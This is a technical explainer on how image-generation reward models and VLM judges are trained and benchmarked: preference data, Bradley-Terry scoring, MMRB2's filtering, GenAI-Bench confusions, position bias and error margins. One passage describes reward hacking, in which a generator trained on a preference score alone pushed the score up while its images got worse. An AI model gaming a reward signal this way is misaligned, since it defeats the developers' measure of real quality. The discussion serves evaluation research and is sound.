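# Evaluating reward models for image generation and measuring the accuracy of judges

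## What image reward models do and why they need testing

An image reward model takes a text prompt and an image and returns a score that should predict how much people would like the image as a response to the prompt. Companies and researchers who build image generators (models that turn a prompt into a picture) use reward models in place of paid human raters. Earlier automatic measures were a poor substitute for those raters. The Fréchet Inception Distance, for years the standard measure, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompt. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ranked six generators by hand. Their reward model produced the same ranking, while the ranking by Fréchet Inception Distance had a correlation of only 0.09 with theirs (1 would mean the same order). This is thin evidence, because it covers only six generators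 and the people who ranked them also built the reward model. But Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with nine generators in *Pick-a-Pic*. Their reward model, PickScore, had a correlation of 0.917 with human raters, while the older distance had a correlation of −0.900, meaning it tended to rank generators higher the less people liked them.

A reward model is one kind of judge, which here means any automatic evaluator whose verdicts someone wants to check against people's. Some judges return a score, while others only pick the better of two images. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the score as r(x, c), where x is the image and c is the prompt.

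### What the scores are for

To rank generators, developers have each generator G make an image for every prompt on a shared list and compare the average scores:

$$\bar r(G) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, c_i)$$

In best-of-N selection, the generator makes N images for a single prompt and the user, or the software, keeps the one with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \{x_1,\dots,x_N\}} r(x, c)$$

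In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the generator's parameters θ so that its images earn higher scores on average, less a penalty (weighted by β) for drifting away from the generator they started with:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

These uses require different kinds of accuracy. An average over thousands of prompts can be reliable even if individual scores contain a lot of random error, provided the errors do not favor one generator. Best-of-N selection requires correctly ranking images from the same generator and prompt, which may look much alike. It can still work well. In experiments by Kirstain and colleagues, raters preferred the image that PickScore selected to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

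Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a reward model, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including exploiting the model's mistakes. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million human votes and used it to improve a generator called FLUX.2-dev. Their final version gained 69 rating points on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote blind between two images. However, that version combined the preference score with checklists of the prompt's requirements and detectors for known tricks that raise the score. When they trained on the preference score alone, it kept climbing while the images soon stopped improving and then got worse, a failure researchers call reward hacking. The same thing happened with PickScore, another reward model.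 Anyone watching only the score would have missed the decline, which is the clearest reason to test a reward model against something other than itself.

### From votes to scores

Most of these reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two images for one prompt and a human label that says which is better, or that they tie. The label gives an order but no score, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives image A the following probability of beating image B:

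$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the difference between the scores. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person votes for A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, or about 69%.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With $r_w$ for the score of the image that the person preferred and $r_l$ for the other, the loss on one pair is

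$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. If the person chose A in the example, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, and the next training step widens the gap slightly. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.17 and the step narrows the gap with a little more than twice the force. As Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, point out, this is ordinary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier. Where annotators rank a longer row of images, developers can split the ranking into pairs. Xu and colleagues had people rank four to nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine without ties yields 36 pairs.

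The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score means little by itself. Reward models also use different scales. In their developers' tables, image generators' average scores range from about −1.2 to 0.3 under ImageReward and from about −0.2 to 10.6 under HPSv3, a reward model from 2025. The formula also imposes a consistent order, so it cannot represent a public that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If A scores 0.8 higher than B and B scores 0.8 higher than C, then A scores 1.6 higher than C and should win 83% of the time.

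Reward scores also represent ties poorly. Equal scores mean each image has a 50% chance of winning, which isn't the same as a person calling the two equal. Kirstain and colleagues, whose data include ties, worked around this by setting the target probability for each image in a tied pair to 50%, so that training pulls the two scores together.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that some labels are wrong. Its model gives each image a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean and a spread, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both images' curves. A wide spread pulls the probability toward one half, which reduces the penalty when a doubtful label contradicts the scores. Accuracy rose modestly, from 76.3% to 76.9% on the paper's own test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's.

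### The families of judge

The oldest family in use grew out of CLIP, a 2021 model with one encoder for text and another for images, which places a picture close to the captions that fit it. PickScore is CLIP with further training on human choices. It turns the prompt and the image into vectors, and the score is their inner product times a constant. HPSv2, introduced in *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), is also a retrained CLIP. ImageReward is usually grouped with these models, although it builds on a related model, BLIP, and mixes the image and text features before a small network computes the score. Xu and colleagues chose BLIP because it scored higher than CLIP in their trials, 65.1% to 63.0% on the full training set. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) notes that ImageReward's score puts more weight on prompt-matching than PickScore's does, because ImageReward's annotators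 rated how well each image matched its prompt.

Image reward models can fail to recognize how the objects in an image relate to each other. Su and colleagues tested whether models could pick the correct one of two descriptions of these relations. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all scored between 48% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

A newer family of reward models starts from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. HPSv3 adds a small network to a seven-billion-parameter VLM so that it outputs a score instead of words. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnifiedReward, which is trained on human judgments and can write either a score for one image or a sentence naming the better of two. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ask their model whether one image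 is better than another and use the probability it assigns to the word "yes" as the reward.

On the spatial test, HPSv3 reached 79.1%, well above the CLIP family. But Su and colleagues found that the VLM it came from scored 89.2% before any preference training, and they conclude that such training weakens visual skill. They saw the same kind of loss when they trained a different VLM. The exact size of HPSv3's loss is uncertain because Su and colleagues name its parent as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Ma and colleagues name Qwen2-VL-7B.

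The remaining family needs no preference training. A researcher gives a general VLM, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, instructions about what makes a good image and asks it to judge the images. The researcher must choose between pointwise judging, in which the model scores each image alone and a program compares the scores, and pairwise judging, in which the model sees both images at once and picks the better one. The CLIP-based scorers and HPSv3 are pointwise. UnifiedReward and the prompted VLMs can work either way.

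The best family depends on the test. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 hard pairs of images from recent generators, where random guessing would be right about half the time. ImageReward agreed with the human label on 54.0% of pairs, HPSv2 on 54.7%, PickScore on 58.6%, UnifiedReward on 59.8% and HPSv3 on 60.2%. The prompted VLMs, with no preference training, did better: 64.1% for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, 70.5% for GPT-5 and 74.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on images from much weaker generators hurts the accuracy of the older reward models.

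Preference training still seems to help a given model, although the largest general models have overtaken smaller specialists without it. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a version of UnifiedReward built on it. Judging pairwise on an older set of image comparisons, the plain model got 60.5% right and the preference-trained one got 67.0%.

### Where the votes came from

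The public datasets used to train these judges date from 2023 on. The first Human Preference Dataset (HPD) has about 25,000 choices in which users of the chat service Discord picked their favorite among images from Stable Diffusion, an open generator. ImageRewardDB has 136,892 compared pairs for 8,878 prompts. Real users wrote the prompts, and trained annotators compared the images. Pick-a-Pic contains the choices of people using a free web app to make their own pictures, and the version used to train PickScore had 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. HPD v2 followed within weeks, with 798,090 choices over 433,760 images from nine generators and a collection of photographs.

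HPDv3, in 2025, extended the series to 1.17 million comparisons, adding newer generators and high-quality photographs to mark the top of the quality range. *HPSv3++* (2026) is narrower, with 212,000 pairs, 95,000 of them labeled for how well the image follows the text and 117,000 for how it looks. Ban and colleagues used five million Arena votes covering more than 100 generators, far more than any of these datasets, but they have announced the release of only a 1,000-item training subset.

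Each dataset's makers usually set some pairs aside for testing, and these pairs became the first benchmarks for judges. A judge's accuracy can vary widely between benchmarks. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, HPSv2 matched 83.3% of the labels in the test set of HPD v2, the dataset it was trained on, and 63.8% of those in Pick-a-Pic's test set.

### A benchmark of five pairs

The usual result of such a test is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Calculating it is simple counting unless the human or the judge calls a tie. The example below has five invented pairs, the last of which is a human tie, and the verdicts of two invented judges. Judge 1 always names a winner. Judge 2 sometimes returns a predicted tie, as a scoring model does when the two scores are equal or closer than a chosen threshold.

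| Pair | Human label | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | tie |
| 4 | B | A | tie |
| 5 | tie | A | tie |

Here are three reasonable ways to count.

| Counting rule | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided pairs only: drop the human tie, and a predicted tie earns nothing | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Exact match: keep all five pairs, and only the same label earns a point | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
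| Half points: as exact match, plus half a point when either the human or the judge calls a tie but not both | 3.5 of 5 (70%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Judge 1 wins under the decided-pairs rule, the judges draw under exact match, and Judge 2 wins under half points. In published tests, Hu and colleagues in effect use the decided-pairs rule, since they remove human ties before scoring, and Kirstain and colleagues give half points. The results differ only because of pairs 3 to 5, where Judge 2 never names a winner. Judge 2 gets no points for those three answers under the decided-pairs rule. Under half points, it gets two and Judge 1 gets one and a half.

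## How human preferences become the answer key

The human labels in the five-pair example were given. For a real benchmark, somebody has to collect them, and the choice of which pairs to keep and whose votes to count affects every accuracy figure. Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), the source of the 1,000 hard pairs on which prompted VLMs beat the older reward models, is a good example because it describes each step.

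### From prompt to label in MMRB2

For the text-to-image part, Hu and colleagues took prompts from five existing benchmarks. They used only the test portions, to reduce the risk that a judge had been trained on them, and sampled prompts across difficulty levels and task types, such as composition, reasoning and writing text inside the picture. Two of the five benchmarks, EvalMuse and OneIG-Bench, supply 668 of the 1,000 final pairs.

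Eight generators then made images for these prompts: GPT-Image-1, three versions of Google's Imagen, two of Google's Gemini image models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. In MMRB2, 57% of the pairs contain two images from the same generator.

Human annotators cost $85 an hour, so Hu and colleagues first used nine VLMs to filter out the easy pairs. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, because VLMs often favor whichever image comes first. The researchers removed a pair if at least 90% of its 18 verdicts agreed, which means at least 17. A model that always picks the first image gives one verdict for each image, so two such models are enough to keep any pair in.

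Three professional annotators, hired through Surge AI, judged each remaining pair without knowing which generator had made which image. They rated each image for faithfulness to the prompt and for quality, then gave an overall preference. Hu and colleagues say the preference scale has seven points, but the form lists six options, from "B is significantly better" to "A is significantly better", and the cut-offs for converting ratings into votes fit six points better than seven. If the options are numbered 1 to 6, the top two count as votes for A, the bottom two as votes for B and the middle two as ties.

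Hu and colleagues then removed pairs whose highest and lowest ratings were more than 4 points apart, pairs whose mean rating fell between 3.0 and 4.0, and pairs whose majority vote was a tie. The invented ratings below show how these rules work on the six options.

| Three ratings | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 5 | 5.33 | Kept, label A |
| 5, 5, 3 | 4.33 | Kept, label A |
| 6, 5, 2 | 4.33 | Kept, label A, with one annotator preferring B |
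| 6, 6, 1 | 4.33 | Removed: ratings 5 points apart |
| 6, 4, 3 | 4.33 | Removed: two of the three votes are ties |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.00 | Removed: mean too close to the middle |

Across text-to-image and two similar tasks, annotators rated about 5,900 pairs that had already passed the VLM filter. These rules removed about half of them, leaving 1,000 for each task. The remaining pairs mostly have a difference that people can point to. In one published example, both images came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and the losing image showed only five people, which didn't match the prompt.

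### What 95.3% agreement means

On the text-to-image pairs that remained, the annotators agreed 95.3% of the time, excluding ties. Hu and colleagues compare the judges' accuracies with a human figure of more than 90%, which is not necessarily the score a person would get on the test.

Hu and colleagues used the same votes to choose the pairs and to measure agreement on them. On the six options, a two-to-one split stays in the set only if the dissenter had a mild preference and at least one of the other two had a strong one. This selection removes nearly all other disagreement before agreement is measured. Surge AI's reviewers also rechecked cases where annotators disagreed and corrected ratings they thought were mistaken, so the three ratings are not fully independent.

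Keeping only the pairs that annotators agree on can inflate measured agreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of all pairs are clear, so each annotator picks the better image 95% of the time, and the other half are toss-ups. Two annotators would then agree on about 70% of all pairs. If we keep only the pairs on which three annotators are unanimous, about 55% remain, and measured agreement on them is 100% by construction. But some of these are toss-ups on which all three happened to agree, and a fourth annotator, who had no part in the selection, would match the label only about 85% of the time.

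These numbers don't apply directly to MMRB2, because its rules are looser than unanimity and nobody knows its real mix of clear pairs and toss-ups. The effect is in the same direction, though, so the 95.3% overstates how often people agree on arbitrary pairs of images. It probably also overstates how well a new annotator would do on the selected pairs. A proper human score would require new annotators, whose answers would be scored against the existing labels in the same way as a judge's.

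A judge could exceed even that score, because the label is a majority vote and a judge could learn to predict majorities better than any single person does. Still, the high agreement suggests that few of the labels are arbitrary. The best judge in Hu and colleagues' test got a quarter of these pairs wrong, and disputed labels are unlikely to explain most of those errors.

### Did the filter handicap the judges that ran it?

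MMRB2 also scores all nine VLMs in the filter as judges. Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3-VL models are not in the filter. One could object that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped decide which pairs to remove, and that they would have judged most of the removed pairs correctly.

Removing easy pairs lowers every judge's score, so that alone is not unfair. Any unfairness would come from pairs where a judge's own verdicts decide whether the pair stays. Suppose the other eight models all name the same winner in both orders, giving 16 matching verdicts. If GPT-5 agrees with them even once, the count reaches 17 and the pair is removed, so the pair stays only if GPT-5 disagrees both times. When the other eight are right, GPT-5 gets no credit for agreeing with them but is still marked down for disagreeing. When they are wrong, GPT-5 is not marked down for agreeing but still gets credit for disagreeing. Gemini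 3 Pro's verdicts don't affect which pairs stay.

The first case should be more common, because the models' consensus is usually right. Hu and colleagues checked the filter on about 400 pairs from the three tasks. The consensus matched the human label on 88.1% of the text-to-image pairs that the filter would remove, compared with 66.4% of those it would keep. So the objection is right that there is a bias against the judges that took part, but the size of that bias is a separate question.

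Hu and colleagues concede that such filtering can introduce bias in principle, but they argue that the judges are diverse and that the 90% threshold restricts removal to near-trivial pairs. The threshold is the stronger defense, because a judge's own vote matters only when the other eight are already almost unanimous. The diversity argument is weaker because, although the nine models vary widely in size and skill, OpenAI and Google made eight of them. "Near-trivial" also understates the difficulty of the removed pairs, since the consensus was wrong on about one in eight. These misjudged pairs could have exposed a blind spot that the judges share, but the filter removes them along with the easy ones.

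Comparing MMRB2 with a benchmark that no VLM filtered in this way gives a rough idea of the size of the handicap. If the handicap were large, judges outside the filter should have a bigger lead on MMRB2 than elsewhere. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports text-to-image accuracies on both MMRB2 and GenAI-Bench, a set of votes from a public website. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B were both outside the filter. Gemini 3 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points on MMRB2 and by 6.9 points on GenAI-Bench. Qwen3-VL-32B trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6.4 points on MMRB2 but leads it by 0.7 points on GenAI-Bench.

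Both comparisons are evidence against the objection. They are indirect, because the two benchmarks differ in prompts, images and voters, and neither comparison includes GPT-5. A small handicap could still exist, and it would matter most for judges within a point or two of each other. Measuring it directly would require rebuilding the filter without GPT-5 and scoring GPT-5 on the resulting pairs.

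### Two datasets called GenAI-Bench

Two unrelated datasets from 2024 have the name GenAI-Bench, and researchers use both to test judges of generated images.

The answer key in the comparison above comes from *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024), a voting website. Visitors enter a prompt, or draw one at random from a stored collection, and see the results of two anonymous generators side by side. They then vote that the left image is better, the right image is better, the two tie or both are bad. The text-to-image part began with about 4,300 votes. An automatic safety filter cut this to about 1,700, mostly by removing sexual prompts. The filter checks only the prompt, so unlike MMRB2's filter, it does not select for difficulty or agreement.

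The other GenAI-Bench is a set of 1,600 prompts from professional designers. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced it, and *GenAI-Bench* (2024) extended the human ratings from 527 prompts to all 1,600. The prompts test composition: counting, comparison, negation and the relations between objects. Three annotators rated each image on its own, from 1 to 5, for how well it matched the prompt. Their agreement on images, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

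| | Arena votes | Compositional prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual citation | Jiang et al., 2024 | Li et al., 2024 |
| Question to the human | Which image is better? | How well does this image match the description? |
| Possible answers | Left, right, tie, both bad | 1 to 5 |
| Votes behind each label | One visitor's | Three annotators' |

The second dataset contains ratings of individual images rather than direct preferences between them. The ratings measure how fully an image shows what the prompt describes, so an ugly image that contains everything in the prompt should get a 5. The dataset's makers nonetheless report a "pairwise accuracy" for judges, which they compute by comparing every rated image with every other, including images made for different prompts. A judge gets credit for a pair when its scores put the two images in the same order as the human ratings, or when the scores and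 the ratings are both tied.

PickScore has a pairwise accuracy of 57.1% on this GenAI-Bench. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.0% for it on the arena votes, with ties and both-bad votes removed. The benchmark and the measure have the same names in both cases, so a reader who saw only those names might think one result was a mistake.

Papers use the name GenAI-Bench for different datasets, and often only the citation shows which one they mean. Hu and colleagues use the compositional prompts to test whether MMRB2 predicts the results of best-of-N selection. Kan and colleagues and the *RationalRewards* paper use the name for the arena votes.

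### Wrong labels in the arena votes

Each arena label comes from a single anonymous visitor, so some are bound to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 350 items from their image, editing and video tasks. They excluded 30 (8.57%) for technical faults and another 17 for unsafe content. Of the remaining 303 votes, they judged 76.2% clearly reasonable, 16.8% vague (a different vote would also have been reasonable) and 6.9% wrong.

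They take this as a sign of reliable data. But the reviewers ran the website and could see the votes they were assessing, which is an easier test than voting blind and reaching the same answer. Even if the review is accurate, it implies a limit on judges' scores. A judge that always gave the sensible answer would match all of the clear votes, perhaps half of the vague ones and none of the wrong ones, for a total of about 85%.

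Kan and colleagues found similar problems when they used the arena votes to test their own reward model. Some images were mismatched and some preference labels were wrong. They asked three experts to relabel the pairs and kept a pair only if all three agreed with the original vote. They call the result GenAI-Bench-Verified.

Every judge in their comparison does better on the verified subset. HPSv3 rises from 70.9% to 81.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 73.9% to 84.8%. Removing wrong labels probably explains only part of these gains. If 6.9% of the labels are wrong, as in the review by Jiang and colleagues, and HPSv3 disagreed with every one of them, removing those pairs would raise its accuracy to 70.9/93.1, or about 76%. The other five points must have another cause, unless wrong labels are much more common in these pairs than in the review.

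The likely source is the selection rule. If all three experts reject the original label, the pair is dropped rather than relabeled. The pair is also dropped if the experts disagree among themselves, even though the original label may have been an honest preference. The verified subset is therefore cleaner and easier, and the two effects can't be separated using the scores.

The cleaning still has some value for ranking judges, because some gain more than others. UnifiedReward's nine-billion-parameter version is slightly ahead of HPSv2 on the original votes, 69.2% to 68.8%, but well behind on the verified subset, 72.8% to 78.1%.

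### Whose preference a label records

Voters sometimes disagree because they like different pictures, not because anyone was careless or made a mistake. A majority label doesn't show this disagreement, and with few voters it doesn't reliably match what most of the public prefers. If 60% of the public prefers image A, the majority of a random panel of three will choose B about 35% of the time. MMRB2's rules remove many pairs that divide people like this, which makes its labels more stable but leaves fewer pairs on which tastes differ.

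Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for those pairs. They had GPT-4o expand short, open-ended prompts into four versions each, with different styles and content, and generated an image from each version. They then discarded the sets that seemed unlikely to divide opinion, nearly the opposite of what Hu and colleagues did. Each participant ranked the four images in 5 to 15 of the remaining sets. The final dataset, PIGBench, has records from 75 users.

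Lee and colleagues' reward model, PIGReward, writes out reasons for some of a user's earlier choices and uses those reasons to decide what the user would care about in a new pair. They compared it with general judges that have no information about the user, and with GPT-4o given the same earlier choices in its prompt. They used PIGBench and three existing datasets that record which user made which choice: Pick-a-Pic, PIP and PASTA. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge predicted the individual user's choice, using the results that include ties.

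| Judge | Pick-a-Pic | PIP | PASTA | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best general judge on that dataset | 59.9% | 51.7% | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with the user's earlier choices | 46.9% | 76.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGReward with the user's earlier choices | 63.8% | 77.8% | 75.4% | 84.9% |

PIGReward beat the best general judge by 17 points on PIGBench, where the images were meant to divide people, but by only about 4 points on Pick-a-Pic. Its accuracy also rose steadily as Lee and colleagues gave it more of a user's choices, from one to eight. Both results fit the idea that PIGReward's advantage comes from knowing the user. GPT-4o also had access to users' choices but did no better than the best general judge on three of the four datasets, so access alone is not enough.

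The exact figures may be unreliable. Nearly all the PIGBench percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had only 53 comparisons, or a small multiple of that. With 53 comparisons, the 17-point lead would be 45 correct answers against 36. Some results for the older reward models also look wrong. Excluding ties, Lee and colleagues give HPSv2 an accuracy of 6.65% on Pick-a-Pic, far below both chance and the 63.8% reported in the HPSv3 paper. The comparison with UnifiedReward, the best general judge on PIGBench, is more believable than those with HPSv2 or PickScore.

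A general judge can score low on such a test without judging badly. If 70% of users prefer image A and 30% prefer image B, a judge that gives everyone the same answer can be right for at most 70% of them. Across all pairs, a general judge's highest possible score is the average size of the majority. On PIGBench that limit is low by design, and UnifiedReward's 67.9% may not be far below it. On MMRB2 the limit is much higher, because Hu and colleagues kept the pairs on which their annotators mostly agreed.

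## Pairwise accuracy and how certain it is

For n preference pairs without human ties, pairwise accuracy has a simple formula. Let $y_i$ be the image that people preferred in pair i and $v_i$ the image that the judge picked. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i = y_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Guessing gets 50% on average, so it makes more sense to measure a score from 50 than from zero. A judge that knew the answer to a share k of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 60.3% corresponds to a k of about 21%, and 74.4% to about 49%. Real judges don't divide their pairs this neatly, but guessing supplies a large part of any score in this range.

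### Position bias

The formula assumes one verdict per pair. But VLMs tend to favor the first image (position bias), so swapping the two images can change the verdict.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measured it on the test set of HPDv3. Each judge compared every pair in the benchmark's original order and again with the images swapped.

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped | Average |
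|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 76.6% |

Anyone who ran only the original order would have credited Gemini 3.1 Pro with nearly 92%.

Gaps this large also depend on how the benchmark arranges its pairs. If the preferred image came first in half of them, a bias toward the first image would raise accuracy on that half and lower it on the other, whichever order the researcher used, and the two columns would be about equal. A 30-point gap is possible only if the preferred image has the same position in at least 65% of pairs. On a benchmark with shuffled positions, equal accuracy in both orders doesn't rule out bias. To detect it, the researcher has to count how often swapping the images changes the verdict.

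Newer models still have this problem. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four recent models compared renderings of generated hand movements, and reversing the order changed their preference in 11.7% to 20.0% of 120 pairs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.0%. Some of these changes could be inconsistency, since a VLM can also give different answers to the same question. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) measured the two effects separately for judges of edited images. A Qwen3.5 model reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the images swapped places, but on only 10.5% when it got the identical question again.

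### Combining the two verdicts

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which then requires a rule for combining the verdicts. Hu and colleagues count each verdict separately on MMRB2, so a judge that is right in only one order gets half credit for the pair. A stricter rule gives credit only if both verdicts are right. If c is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and s the share that it gets right in exactly one, then

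$$\text{averaged accuracy} = c + \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{strict accuracy} = c$$

Three invented judges, none of which looks at the images, show how far the rules can differ.

| Judge | Averaged | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first image | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for every verdict | 50% | 25% |
| Flips a coin once per pair and keeps the answer | 50% | 50% |

Averaging gives all three the same score. The strict rule distinguishes them, but it has no single chance level, so a strict score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the judge is. Publishing both scores would solve this, because they differ by s/2 and readers could therefore calculate s.

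The choice of rule matters a lot for real judges. On HPDv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.7% in one order and 61.5% in the other, for an average of 76.6%. Its strict accuracy, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, can't exceed the lower score of 61.5%. It also can't be below 53.2%, the smallest possible overlap between the two sets of correct answers.

Hu and colleagues' protocol penalizes judges with high position bias, as they say, but only by pulling their scores toward 50%. The averaged score suits someone who asks the judge once, in random order. Someone who asks twice and acts only when the verdicts agree will make correct decisions at the strict rate and no decision on pairs where the verdicts conflict. As *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out, discarding the conflicting pairs leaves the instability in place and reduces the number of pairs with a usable result.

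An evaluator can keep those pairs if the judge's answer probabilities are available. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds up the judge's log-odds for an image over the two orders. Suppose the log-odds for image A are +1.5 when A comes first and −0.7 when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the sum is +0.8, so A wins. A constant preference for the first position cancels because it adds to one term and subtracts the same amount from the other.

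Chang and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B choose the best of eight images by comparing every pair. When the model saw each pair in only one order, rearranging the eight images changed the winner in 48.4% of groups. Asking in both orders reduced this to 15.6% when they counted votes and to zero when they summed the log-odds.

### Scores of prompted VLMs on MMRB2

GPT-4o, a common judge in older benchmarks, scored only 60.3% on MMRB2's 1,000 text-to-image pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is no longer suitable for evaluating the best generators. Larger judges weren't always more accurate, as the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, scored below the version with 32 billion.

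*Auto-Rubric as Reward*, from May 2026, and Kan and colleagues, from August, add newer models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Hu and colleagues | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | Kan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 57.6 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | | |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62.0 | | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | | |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 67.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | | 70.5 |
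| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | | | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 75.1 | 74.4 |

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a separate project with a similar name, reports 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. None of these results covers later models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Kan and colleagues may have reused Gemini 3 Pro's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report 74.4% on text-to-image and 74.9% on image editing, the same scores that Hu and colleagues report for Gemini 3 Pro, though this could be a coincidence. If they did reuse the results, the 75.1% in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* is the only score in the table measured on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it is 0.7 points above Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4%.

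Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9% with the method from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, the highest score for a prompted VLM in these papers. The method starts from as few as 100 labeled pairs. For each pair, a VLM writes five candidate lists of criteria that explain why people preferred the winner. The method then checks whether each list leads to the human choice, and revises or discards those that don't. A model merges the remaining lists into a single rubric, which goes into the judge's instructions. The judge's parameters don't change. The rubric also raised GPT-5's score from 70.5% to 74.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 57.6% to 62.7%.

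### The margin of error

A different set of 1,000 pairs, built in the same way, would have given each judge a somewhat different score. For one verdict per pair, the standard error of an accuracy p is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an accuracy of p = 0.70 on n = 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, either way, from 67.2% to 72.8%. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 8,100 pairs.

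MMRB2 has two verdicts per pair, and Hu and colleagues say that this improves the statistics by increasing the sample size. It would be a mistake to put n = 2,000 into the formula, though. Both verdicts concern the same prompt and images, and a judge that miscounts the people in a picture will probably miscount them in either order. The correct approach is to give each pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and work out the error from the 1,000 pair scores, which gives

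$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) - s/4}{n}}$$

If the judge never changes its answer, s is zero and the second order adds nothing, so the standard error is still 1.45 points. If the judge is right in only one order on 20% of pairs, the error falls to 1.26 points. It falls to 1.02 points, the value for 2,000 independent verdicts, only when s is 42%. A narrow interval isn't a sign of a good judge, because a judge that always picks the first image has an s of 100% and scores exactly 50% on any set of pairs, with no sampling error.

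The same caution applies when researchers use such a judge to compare generators. *ReCAST* (2026) follows the MMRB2 protocol with Gemini 3.5 Flash and reports the share of wins among 2,000 verdicts, two for each of 1,000 prompts. The margin of error should be calculated from the 1,000 prompts, not the 2,000 verdicts.

Published "±" figures often leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of pairs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* gives its best result as 78.9 ± 0.2, where 0.2 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same pairs, so it reflects only how much the judge's answers vary between runs. The uncertainty from having only 1,000 pairs is about 2.5 points either way, using the formula for one verdict per pair.

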